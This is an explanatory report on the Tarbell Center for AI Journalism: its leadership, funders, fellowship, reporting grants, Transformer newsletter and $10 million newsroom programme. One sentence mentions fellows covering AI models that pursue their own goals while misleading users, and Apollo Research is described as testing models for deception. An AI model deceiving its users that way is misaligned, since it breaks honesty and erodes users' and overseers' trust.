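# The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: its leaders, funders, fellowship and grants

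## Who founded the Tarbell Center, who leads it and who pays for it?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell) is a nonprofit that trains journalists to report on artificial intelligence and pays for some of their reporting. Its main programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, gives reporters a course on AI and then nine months of paid work in a newsroom such as Bloomberg, the Guardian or Time. Tarbell also makes grants for particular stories, supports senior writers and has started its own publication, Transformer. It is named after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist who exposed the business methods of John D. Rockefeller's oil trust in the early 1900s. Weinberg (1998), in *The Lessons of Ida Tarbell*, calls her 815-page *The History of the Standard Oil Company* probably the greatest work of investigative journalism ever written.

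Most of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about the dangers of AI. They belong largely to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them give priority to preventing catastrophes, and AI is among their main concerns. The AI safety movement is a looser group of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help terrorists make a pathogen.

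Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a leading funder of both groups and by far the largest funder of Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that it was set up to manage the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, also lists grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the same grant can appear under the name Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

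### From Training for Good to the Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, wrote a research thesis on AI-generated literature at Trinity College Dublin. Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit that helps people start charities, later chose him from about 3,000 candidates for its incubation programme. In 2021 he helped found Training for Good, which ran fellowships for people early in their careers. In its application for 2024 funding, Tarbell described him as the founder of Training for Good. In his biography for its 2025 fundraiser, Tarbell used the safer description of co-founder, both for Training for Good and for another group, the Talos Network.

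The Tarbell Fellowship began as a Training for Good programme. Some accounts date it to 2022, when Crosson launched it, and others to 2023, the first cohort's year. fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for Tarbell Fellowship Programme 2023* (2023) is a notice with a deadline of 1 October 2023, so despite its title it sought applicants for the second cohort, which started in 2024.

Training for Good wanted that first cohort to work on the most pressing global problems, not only AI. It chose five full-time fellows from more than 950 candidates. Three went to Time, one went to Coda and one freelanced with the New Yorker. In its application for 2024, Tarbell described what four of them were doing next. One expected to cover global development at Time, and another expected to cover nuclear policy and national security at Semafor. A third had a New Yorker piece coming out on intimate partner violence,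 and the fourth had settled on covering risks from AI.

From 2024 the programme took only people who would cover AI. It seems to have narrowed its focus in the second half of 2023. When Open Philanthropy announced a September 2023 grant, it described a fellowship for reporters on emerging technologies, "especially" AI, but the call for applicants that autumn asked for journalists interested in AI.

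In 2024 the organisation still had no charity of its own and worked through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives tax-deductible gifts on behalf of a project. The sponsor was Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland. *Tarbell*, the group's old page on the donation platform Every.org, lists the group's formal name as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as"). By July of that year, when Tarbell (2024) advertised three jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, the fellowship had become one of three programmes and the organisation called itself simply "Tarbell".

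Tarbell adopted the longer name within about a year. A forum account under that name dates from January 2025, although it may have been renamed since. By September 2025 Tarbell was raising money as the Tarbell Center. Its legal status also changed. On its newer Every.org page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it describes itself as an independent public charity incorporated under its own name.

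Training for Good continued to exist separately from Tarbell. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* records that in January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $461,069 for the organisation's other fellowship, a seven-month programme on European technology policy. That grant was unrelated to journalism and is not part of Tarbell's funding.

### The people in charge

Crosson is executive director and president, and Sawyer Bernath is operations director and treasurer, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. This is an entry in a database of AI safety grants that Manifund, a charitable giving platform, compiles from public sources. The entry put the team at 12 people in October 2026.

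Bernath came from the AI safety field. He was executive director of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics. Tarbell's 2025 biography also lists him as a board member of FAR AI, a research organisation, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Both organisations and Tarbell received awards from the same donor in the same 2025 funding round.

The other two senior figures Tarbell introduced in its 2025 fundraiser have worked in newsrooms. Leah Harrison, the partnerships director, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg as a reporter, a newsroom trainer and the managing editor of QuickTake. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, was a news editor at The Economist. He also co-founded the AI Safety Communications Centre, which put journalists in touch with AI safety experts. An earlier colleague, Emily Dardaman, joined as AI journalism lead from the consulting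 firm BCG, where she had researched the effects of advanced AI on society.

Tarbell's July 2024 job advertisements show the same mixture. For the operations posts, it hoped for people "passionate about reducing risks from artificial intelligence" and considered familiarity with newsrooms a strong plus but not a requirement. For the fellowship manager, who would deal with editors, it was especially interested in candidates with three or more years in a newsroom.

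### The funders

Manifund has found 17 grants to Tarbell from 11 funders, totaling $25,993,457. The amounts below come from Manifund. The years come from the funders' records, Manifund and the donor list in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry last revised in July 2026.

| Funder | Amount | Share | Grants | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% | 5 | including 2023 |
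| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,110,000 | 8.1% | 3 | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% | 1 | 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% | 1 | 2024 |
| Individual donors | $39,193 | 0.2% | 7 | various |

The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that build up the effective altruism movement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the risks of AI, has received money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, so the smaller funders are not wholly separate from it.

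Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists a $999,000 grant from Coefficient in September 2023, for the fellowship and for Training for Good's general costs. Open Philanthropy first published the grant as $575,000, and Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in February 2025. If Manifund counts this grant among the five, the other four average about $5.5 million each, which suggests how much the funder's commitment has grown. Open Philanthropy placed the 2023 grant in its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction" rather than under journalism. Critics of the fellowship emphasise such ties, and a later section discusses their arguments.

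Tarbell's donor lists name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while Manifund names Tallinn, but they mean the same gifts. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, provides the money, and the fund organises the advice he acts on. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the procedure. Twelve advisers, called recommenders, each enter a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. They discuss the applications and adjust their curves. Tallinn enters his own curves, which express how far he wants to defer to each adviser. Software uses all the curves to calculate a sum for each applicant, and Tallinn can change the sums at the end.

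Tarbell was awarded $783,000 in the 2025 round. Slightly more than half, $402,000, came from what the fund calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated adviser that averages the curves of all the real ones. This suggests that Tarbell had fairly broad support among the advisers rather than one enthusiast. The advisers assigned to focus on "freedom" contributed only $47,000. The total includes a $200,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave the same amount.

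Manifund dates another $807,000 from Tallinn to September 2026. Subtracting both awards from his total leaves $520,000, presumably the 2024 award. That would fit the Washington Examiner's finding in late 2025 that Tarbell reported between $100,000 and $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The 2024 and 2025 awards together would have exceeded that range, so Tarbell had probably not yet counted the 2025 award in full. Tarbell reported the same range for the Future of Life Institute, and the $150,000 Manifund lists falls within it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as the source of some grants in the 2026 round, but Manifund credits Tarbell's to Tallinn alone.

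The total is too high in one respect, but it also leaves out some donors. Civic Tech Field Guide lists seven who are missing from Manifund's list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, but it gives no amounts for them. Tarbell refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, so no large donor should be missing from both lists because it wanted to stay anonymous.

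The excess is money that Tarbell has since returned. In September 2025 it opened an appeal on Manifund's platform, with Tallinn pledging to match donations, and six people gave $28,650. On 24 September 2026 Tarbell announced that it had returned all of it, about a tenth of one percent of what it had raised. It also said it would stop accepting money through Manifund and stop advertising its own funding there, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and pleaded guilty to her part in it. Manifund's database still includes the six gifts. Without them the total is $25,964,807 and Coefficient's share is still 89%.

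### The budget and the plan to triple it

Tarbell has published its spending plans mostly in job advertisements. In one for a finance associate, it described tripling its annual budget from $4 million to more than $14 million over two years, although the larger figure is closer to three and a half times the smaller. In another, for someone to run hiring and staff policy, it gave the years as 2025 and 2027 and said it expected to take on ten or more new staff and at least 25 fellows a year. Much of the increase would go to grants. When Tarbell advertised for a director of grantmaking, it said grantmaking could become its largest programme, and in October 2026 it announced $10 million for newsrooms and media projects.

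Tarbell has quickly raised its goals. On its old Every.org page, it said it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029 and become about as large as the Pulitzer Center, a well-established funder of journalism. In its 2025 fundraiser, it aimed for 10,000 stories by 2030 and sought an additional $6.4 million for 2026, including $500,000 for a first trial of grants to newsrooms.

Marcus Abramovitch gave $7,500 in the Manifund appeal but wrote that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been especially cost-effective so far. He admitted that he had not done many calculations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the advisers in Tallinn's 2025 round, was unsure that the field needed more investment, since he never had trouble finding technology reporting to read. He still thought Tarbell was "pretty unique" and would have been happy for it to have more money. Neither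 had looked closely at the accounts.

Tarbell said in the same advertisements that it had raised about $20 million since 2023. Manifund's later total is about $6 million higher, and Tallinn's September 2026 award accounts for only a small part of the difference. The rest may be newer funding from Coefficient, the only funder on the list that gives on such a scale.

Tarbell has tried to broaden its funding. Abramovitch complained about how hard it was working to raise money from anyone but Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn's matching pledge was partly meant to attract other donors. The public has given little. Tarbell raised $28,650 on Manifund, and its Every.org appeal showed $42,428 against a goal of $400,000. All the funders in Manifund's database other than Coefficient have given about $2.9 million since Tarbell began. That is less than its budget for 2025, and the budget it plans for 2027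 is larger.

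## How does the fellowship work, and where have its reporters gone?

Applications for the 2027-28 Tarbell fellowship closed on 22 November 2026. Successful applicants will start training in June 2027, join a newsroom in September and finish in May 2028. These dates come from the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* web page. The fellowship is full-time, and Tarbell tells fellows not to combine it with a graduate degree.

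### Getting in

In the previous round, the initial application took about an hour, according to Tarbell's advertisement on the job site Mediabistro. Applicants sent a CV, answered some short questions and attached one to three writing samples. The next stage was a timed writing task of two to four hours on AI journalism. In the current round, this task takes place in December and January. Tarbell holds its interviews in January and February, newsrooms hold theirs in February and March, and the final selection is in late March.

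Few applicants become fellows. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025), by a member of staff, describes a job opening on the fellowship team that included vetting more than 2,000 applications. If that many people applied for the 20 places Tarbell planned for 2026, about one in a hundred got in.

For the 2026 fellowship, Tarbell welcomed applicants from around the world and said it could support visas in some cases. It now aims the fellowship mainly at people who already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong, where its partner newsrooms have their offices. It says it rarely sponsors visas and needs the newsroom's approval to do so.

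Tarbell has also changed how it describes its ideal applicant. In its call for 2024 applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tarbell argued that journalism is a neglected career among people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. For 2025, it repeated the argument and wrote that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025) omits both the argument and the phrase, and describes the ideal applicant as someone thinking deeply about the implications of transformative AI.

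According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The 2025 wording is hard to reconcile with that, but it described an ideal, not a requirement, and in the 2024 call Tarbell also asked for people who want to know the truth of a story even when it conflicts with what they already believe.

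### The training

The course, AI Journalism Fundamentals, runs remotely from 7 June to 6 August 2027. It covers both AI and journalism because fellows have different backgrounds. Some are reporters who need to learn how AI systems work and how governments and companies try to control them. Others have worked in machine learning or AI policy and need to learn how to find sources and write to a deadline. Fellows hand in assignments, which Tarbell grades, and attend guest lectures. Past speakers have included the technology reporter Kevin Roose.

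The course is now a full-time commitment, much heavier than the early ones. Fellows in the 2024 programme were to study only AI, for about ten hours a week over eight weeks, and then spend a fortnight at a summit in Oxford. By 2025 Tarbell had lengthened the course to ten weeks, added journalism to it and replaced the Oxford fortnight with a week in San Francisco. Tarbell has provisionally set the next summit for 16 to 20 August 2027, with workshops, speakers and networking events, and will pay for travel and accommodation.

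### The placement

Tarbell and the newsrooms both influence where fellows are placed. In its application for 2024 funding, Tarbell said it arranged placements case by case, according to the fellow's skills and the outlet's needs. Newsrooms now interview candidates before the final selection, so an editor can presumably turn one down. A good candidate whom no editor wants may therefore not become a fellow.

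Tarbell pays the fellow's salary. Other terms vary by outlet, presumably including which organisation formally employs the fellow. Tani reports that The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The Information have largely treated their fellows like junior employees. Fellows work as reporters in the newsroom, and their stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's.

Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors have editorial control over what fellows produce, but it does stay in touch with them. The vacancy its staff member described also involved mentoring fellows during their placements at outlets such as Bloomberg and the Guardian.

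A placement can last longer than nine months. For the 2025 programme, Tarbell said it was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months if there was "mutual interest". Some early fellows accepted another 12 months at their host newsroom, so Tarbell paid for them to work there for nearly two years. For 2027-28, Tarbell again offers a possible extra year.

Fellows' pay has risen quickly. Tarbell offered $35,000 to $50,000 for 2024, up to $50,000 for 2025, and $60,000 to $80,000 for 2026. For 2027-28 it offers $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the local cost of living. In 2026 it introduced a senior rate of $90,000 to $110,000 for fellows with at least five years in journalism or AI. The senior rate for 2027-28 is $115,000 to $135,000, and candidates need at least seven years of professional experience and a strong record.

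The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 stipend covered only the nine-month placement, while Tarbell now refers to salaries, which may be annual rates. The $50,000 stipend was equivalent to about $67,000 a year. Even on that basis, the top of the ordinary range would have risen by about 80% in two years. An experienced reporter could hardly have left a staff job in New York or San Francisco for the old stipend, and Tarbell now wants such people. It described the 2025 programme as for early-career journalists and the 2026 programme as for "early and mid-career" journalists.

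### The cohorts and their newsrooms

| Cohort | Fellows | Newsrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7, of whom 5 full-time | Time (3), Coda (1), freelance with the New Yorker (1) |
| 2024 | 7 | including MIT Technology Review, The Information and Time |
| 2025 | 16 | including Bloomberg, the Guardian, MIT Technology Review, NBC News, the South China Morning Post and Time |
| 2026-27 | 20 planned | Tarbell hoped to add outlets such as the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times |

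The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Washington Examiner, and Tarbell gave the same number for 2025 in its September 2025 fundraiser. The list of 2024 hosts comes from Tarbell's old page on Every.org. The last row shows the 20 fellows Tarbell planned for in the September fundraiser, not how many took up places. Five of the 20 were to be senior fellows.

Tarbell has found it easier to attract large newsrooms over time. When it invited applications for 2025, it announced 12 hosts, including Time and the Los Angeles Times but also much smaller outlets such as the newsletters ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News were not on the list and must have joined later. By October 2026 Tarbell also named CBS News and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, among its past hosts.

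Time has hosted fellows most often, with four by late 2025 according to Tani. Semafor ended one placement in 2025 after a few weeks.

In its fundraiser, Tarbell named six of the reporters it had placed: Rocket Drew at The Information, Aisha Down at the Guardian, Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post, Harry Booth at Time, Jakub Kraus at Lawfare and Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times. Lawfare is a specialist publication on law and national security.

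### What the fellows write about

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 cohort's articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Several fellows wrote about harm to individuals, such as chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders. Others covered deepfakes, the security of private data, cheating with AI, bias in AI models and the electricity that data centres use. Some wrote about models that pursue their own goals while misleading users, a central worry of the AI safety movement. Most of the other subjects would interest technology editors unfamiliar with that movement.

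Fellows have sometimes reported good news about AI. In October 2025 the fellow at the South China Morning Post, presumably Chow, wrote about a Chinese technology firm that said AI had made its research more efficient. A few days later the same reporter covered a study that found chatbots might damage people's mental health by flattering them too much. Both stories began with someone else's findings, and the company had an interest in the result it reported. A reporter on this beat would probably have covered either story without Tarbell's help.

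The fellow at NBC News challenged a company more directly that month. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven of OpenAI's critics had received subpoenas they considered a form of intimidation. A later section covers Tarbell's own connection to that story.

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, rates the fellows highly as interviewers. He wrote in September 2025 that several had contacted him for articles. They were often less experienced than their senior colleagues, he said, but they had read the paper they were asking about, made fewer factual errors and asked critical questions about the limits of the work. He added that by better articles he did not mean ones that agreed with him. Hobbhahn works in AI safety and was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time,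 so he is hardly a neutral judge, but an editor could check for the specific habits he described.

### Do the fellows stay in journalism?

In September 2025 Tarbell reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. It did not give the number of people, but the cohort sizes suggest it was five out of twelve. Only the first two cohorts, of five and seven fellows, could have finished by then. This estimate assumes that everyone in the second cohort was full-time.

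The rest were freelancing, still at their host newsrooms on extensions that Tarbell paid for, or in what Tarbell called "impactful roles outside of journalism". Tarbell did not give a number for each group.

With so few people, one more job would have raised the figure to 50%. Some of those on extensions may have found permanent posts since. The 42% describes a small and early part of the programme, because the 16 fellows of 2025 were due to finish their placements in May 2026, which would have more than doubled the number of alumni.

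A job in journalism also doesn't necessarily involve covering AI. Time and Semafor hired two fellows from the first cohort, who are probably among the five, and neither expected to specialise in AI. Their hiring was consistent with the programme's original, broader aims, but the 42% figure overstates how many reporters the fellowship had added to the AI beat.

In its application for 2024 funding, Tarbell gave a 60% chance that at least one of that year's five planned fellows would be covering AI at a major newsroom five years later. It defined a major newsroom as one with more than five million monthly readers, and covering AI as devoting at least a fifth of one's writing to it. The target was low, but it measures Tarbell's goal better than the 42% does. The result will not be known until about 2029.

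Neither measure can show what the fellows would have done without Tarbell. Tarbell picked the first five full-time fellows from more than 950 applicants, partly for their writing, and they might well have found jobs in journalism anyway. One of them published an article on nursing homes in 2022, the year before the first cohort started, yet Tarbell cited it in the funding application as part of the fellowship's success and expected it to lead to major legislation. Comparing the fellows with applicants who reached the last interviews and narrowly missed a place would give a much better estimate of the fellowship's effect, because those applicants were probably about as talented.

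The case that Tarbell adds something is stronger for its placements than for its fellows' careers. NBC News took on its fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the next month, reportedly for budget reasons. A newsroom in that position probably would not have paid for another AI reporter itself. In the announcement posted by Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*, Tarbell similarly says it aims to give newsrooms the capacity to cover AI. The gain would be smaller at other newsrooms if the free reporter replaced a junior one they would otherwise have hired, as might happen.

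Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wondered in his November 2025 review, which Manifund reproduces, whether people trying to do this kind of work even need fellowships. He also questioned whether the field needed more investment. He still favoured giving Tarbell more money because he thought journalism in general needs to be better, that Tarbell had sponsored at least one person who went on to do good work, and that a small amount of money per person could help people get established.

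That last reason is weaker now. Tarbell advertised stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 two weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, but an ordinary fellow in 2027-28 can earn up to $120,000.

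## What do Tarbell's grants, residencies and own publication support?

Journalists who do not want to spend a year as a fellow can ask Tarbell to pay for a single piece of reporting.

### Reporting grants and residencies

In the round that closed on 12 July 2026, Tarbell offered grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for original reporting on AI, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world could apply. The money could cover any cost of the reporting, including the journalist's time. Payment for time probably matters most to freelancers, because outlets often pay them a flat fee per article.

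Tarbell wanted stories on six subjects: the companies that build the most advanced AI, AI policy and politics, AI in government and the military, AI's effects on labour, developments in China, and explainers and analysis. Its May 2025 call, which Roush (2025) posted, already included most of these but did not name labour or China.

The upper limit was $15,000, "and occasionally more", in May 2025, and remained $15,000 for the round that closed that September. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* that Tarbell had raised it to $20,000 by late January 2026. The rise may have been smaller in practice, since Tarbell had already made exceptions.

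The fullest account of the grant terms is *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a notice from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD) about the September 2025 round. Tarbell wanted experienced journalists, especially those who had done investigations, and preferred but did not require a background in AI or technology. Applicants did not need an outlet to apply, but before Tarbell paid them, they had to produce a letter of interest from an editor at an outlet that could accept grant funding for stories.

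According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, Tarbell judges pitches on the story's potential impact, its reach among influential audiences, the journalist's experience and the project's feasibility. A trade publication that officials read could therefore score higher on reach than a website with many more readers. Tarbell mainly funds written journalism in established outlets but will consider other formats, according to its call on the website of the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing.

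Tarbell pays for the reporting, but an editor still has to accept the story. In the review on Manifund, Zvi Mowshowitz described this part of Tarbell's work as sponsoring "article placement", which he thought was reasonably priced. That phrase wrongly suggests that Tarbell buys space in a publication.

On its newer Every.org page, Tarbell lists 12 stories it is proud to have supported, but not the sums or the programme that paid for each. Several appeared in outlets that do not seem to have hosted fellows, so they probably came from grants or residencies. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, reported that files on the code-sharing site GitHub showed a federal agency's interest in Grok, Elon Musk's AI model. Solomon investigated an American AI company that had avoided fines and defied regulators across Europe. A story in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico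 examined the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, but the Bureau has hosted fellows, so a fellow may have written it.

Four of the 12 are about testing AI models or the danger that AI could help engineer a pandemic. The other eight cover subjects ranging from AI's energy use to software agents that gamble.

The Future of Life Institute gave its $150,000 for these grants, but its grant record, *Tarbell*, describes them more narrowly, as funding for original reporting on "current & future harms from AI". The gift equaled about 43% of the $350,000 that Tarbell planned to award in reporting grants in 2025.

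The residencies give senior journalists time and resources for in-depth reporting on AI. In 2024 Tarbell also offered residents money to explore entrepreneurial projects or learn about AI, but by late 2025 it mentioned only the reporting. At that point it said its fellowship, grants and residencies had supported more than 50 journalists. The first three fellowship cohorts had 30 fellows in total, so at least 20 people had probably received a grant or a residency.

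### Transformer

Transformer began as a private weekly summary of AI news that Shakeel Hashim sent to hundreds of people in government, universities and nonprofits. He then opened it to the public as a briefing for policymakers with a focus on AI safety. It remained mostly a one-person newsletter until September 2025, when Hashim announced a team of reporters and editors in "Welcome to Transformer 2.0".

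The first articles after the relaunch covered a plan to stop chip smuggling by tracking chips' locations, the often misguided debate about AI's environmental impact, and a Californian AI bill. Transformer also began publishing opinion pieces by outside writers. Its staff page now lists six people. Jasper Jackson, the managing editor, came from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and Jamie Condliffe, the opinion editor, had worked at the New York Times. Hashim was once head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the page.

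In Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), its staff write that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and a chance that such technology would pose large risks to society. They say Transformer covers AI "through that lens", though they do not claim to know how likely either possibility is, and they promise to publish a range of opinions.

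In its issue of 16 October 2026, for example, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) led with the troubles of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group had launched with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Hashim wrote, as he had before, that it aims to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". The figures are ordinary political reporting, but few general newspaper editors would allow that sentence in a news story.

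Transformer's readership is small but growing. In *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, a job advertisement from April 2026, Hashim reported more than 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington, and a goal of more than 20,000 by the end of the year. The advertisement also mentions paid LinkedIn campaigns, which may account for some of the growth. Subscriber numbers are a poor measure of influence for a publication that wants to reach a few thousand decision-makers. Tarbell prefers to point out that the New York Times, the Financial Times and Politico have cited Transformer.

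Transformer seems to be legally part of Tarbell. It calls itself a project of Tarbell, and Tarbell is its publisher. In the April advertisement, Tarbell also offers to pay most of American staff's health insurance premiums, which suggests that it employs them.

Transformer says it is editorially independent of Tarbell and its funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving. Funders do not choose or review stories, and Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It said in 2025 that it did not accept advertising or sponsorship. That protects it from pressure by AI companies that might otherwise advertise, but leaves it more dependent on donors.

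Tarbell has more control over Transformer, which it publishes, than over the work of a fellow it pays for at another publication. A fellow at Time works for Time's editors, who can reject or rewrite a story and who risk the magazine's reputation if it is wrong. Transformer's senior editor is one of Tarbell's leaders, and nobody outside Tarbell has to approve what the publication runs. Transformer says its work does not represent the views of Tarbell, its fellows or its other grantees. Even so, a reader could fairly hold Tarbell responsible for Transformer in a way they could not for an article in Time.

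### The $10 million programme

Tani (2026) first reported, in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* on 4 October 2026, that Tarbell would start making grants to institutions. Tarbell aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). Existing outlets can use the money for new reporting teams, investigative units or sections on AI. Grants are also available for new media ventures and individual series.

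Tarbell's grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, although it may give several million dollars to selected projects. These figures come from *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarizes Tani's report. An AI system drafted the summary, and Abu-Fadel edited it.

The priorities overlap heavily with those for reporting grants. Tarbell again wants scrutiny of the leading AI companies, explainers, and coverage of labour markets and China. It now lists investigations of lobbying and campaign finance separately from coverage of policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union. It has also added reporting on incidents involving AI and on AI's "transformative potential", which could include stories about benefits. AI in government and the military is no longer a separate priority.

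The largest award so far is $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a video show and podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to present "Hard Fork" for the New York Times. The show belongs to Machine Gods Media, a company that Roose and Newton own equally, and NPR, the American public radio network, distributes it and sells its advertising, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show*. The money therefore presumably goes to the presenters' company, not to NPR, although reports often call the show NPR's podcast.

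They planned two episodes a week, one of interviews and one of news and analysis, with radio broadcasts from early 2027. Roose told Flynn and Fischer that the presenters were neither "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, nor "accelerationists", who want to develop it as fast as possible. Newton said they chose NPR partly because its radio audience includes people involved in making policy in Washington. Tarbell looks for a similar audience when it judges pitches for reporting grants.

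The other award, $250,000, goes to NPR's Power and Influence desk for coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power. It appears to count towards the $10 million, because Roush, whose item seems to follow Tarbell's own announcement closely, names the desk and the show as the programme's first two grantees. Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, which reprints the start of Tani's report, says that Tarbell is backing the desk "separately", but this may only mean that there are two grants. Tarbell's fellowship page also lists NPR as a partner newsroom, so it could receive a fellow too.

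The two awards total $730,000, about 7% of the promised money. The remaining $9.27 million would pay for about 18 grants at the normal maximum, and a single $2 million grant would use more than a fifth of it. The two NPR projects appear to be the only recipients Tarbell has announced. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026, so Tarbell will probably pay out most of the money in 2027.

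### How large is the increase?

Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell committed about $400,000 over the previous four years, mostly through programmes for early-career journalists and individual reporting projects. The new $10 million pledge is 25 times that amount. Tarbell plans to spend it in about 15 months, a rate of about $8 million a year, or about 80 times the earlier average of $100,000. The grant to "Machine Gods" alone is larger than the previous four years' total.

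The $400,000 cannot include the fellowship, despite the reference to early-career journalists. The 2025 cohort alone would have cost that much even at half the maximum stipend. The figure probably covers only the reporting grants, since Abu-Fadel says the earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000.

The $400,000 looks low even for those. Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in 2025 alone and ran at least two more rounds in 2026. Either Tarbell gave much less than it planned or the $400,000 leaves something out. If Tarbell did give $350,000 in 2025, the new programme will spend at about 23 times that rate.

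The new programme will spend about twice as much per year as Tarbell's entire $4 million budget before its expansion. Most of the increase is money for other organisations, whereas Tarbell previously spent largely on its own programmes.

### What changes when a newsroom gets the money?

Tarbell awards reporting grants for particular stories, based on proposals. Its institutional grants may fund a team before anyone knows what the team will report, and Roush reports that the newsroom will make all editorial decisions. Tarbell therefore has less say over each story than it does with reporting grants, but more influence over which subjects a newsroom can afford to cover, because it can pay for a whole desk.

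A larger grant also creates a longer commitment. A freelancer who finishes a $10,000 investigation can move on. A $250,000 grant would cover little more than two reporters' salaries for about a year, at the top of Tarbell's ordinary range for fellows. If NPR used the money to hire people, it would have to find another source for their salaries when the grant ran out, or ask Tarbell for more. Its editors would then have a reason to stay on good terms with Tarbell, even if Tarbell never mentioned a particular story.

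Disclosure is also harder for a desk than for a single article. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, and a line at the end is enough for one article. But a desk produces many stories, and some may involve Tarbell's funders or their allies. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. The Power and Influence desk, for example, covers AI, politics and money, so it will have to investigate those committees as well as the industry's.

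It may also be harder to tell what the money achieved. A freelancer with no other funding for a project might have to abandon it without a grant. Roose and Newton had already made their deal with NPR and hired two producers by mid-September, more than two weeks before the grant became public. Tarbell may have promised the money earlier, but the show could probably have gone ahead without it. In that case, the grant made the show bigger or more secure, and perhaps allowed its owners to hire more people. Abu-Fadel reports that Crosson considers newsroom resources important to strong coverage and expects the fund to let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. It will be easier to judge whether the fund has widened that range when Tarbell has chosen more recipients.

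## Does the funding compromise the journalism?

In October 2025, NBC News published the Tarbell fellow's story about the subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) that OpenAI had sent to its critics. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. Tani reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the connection, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

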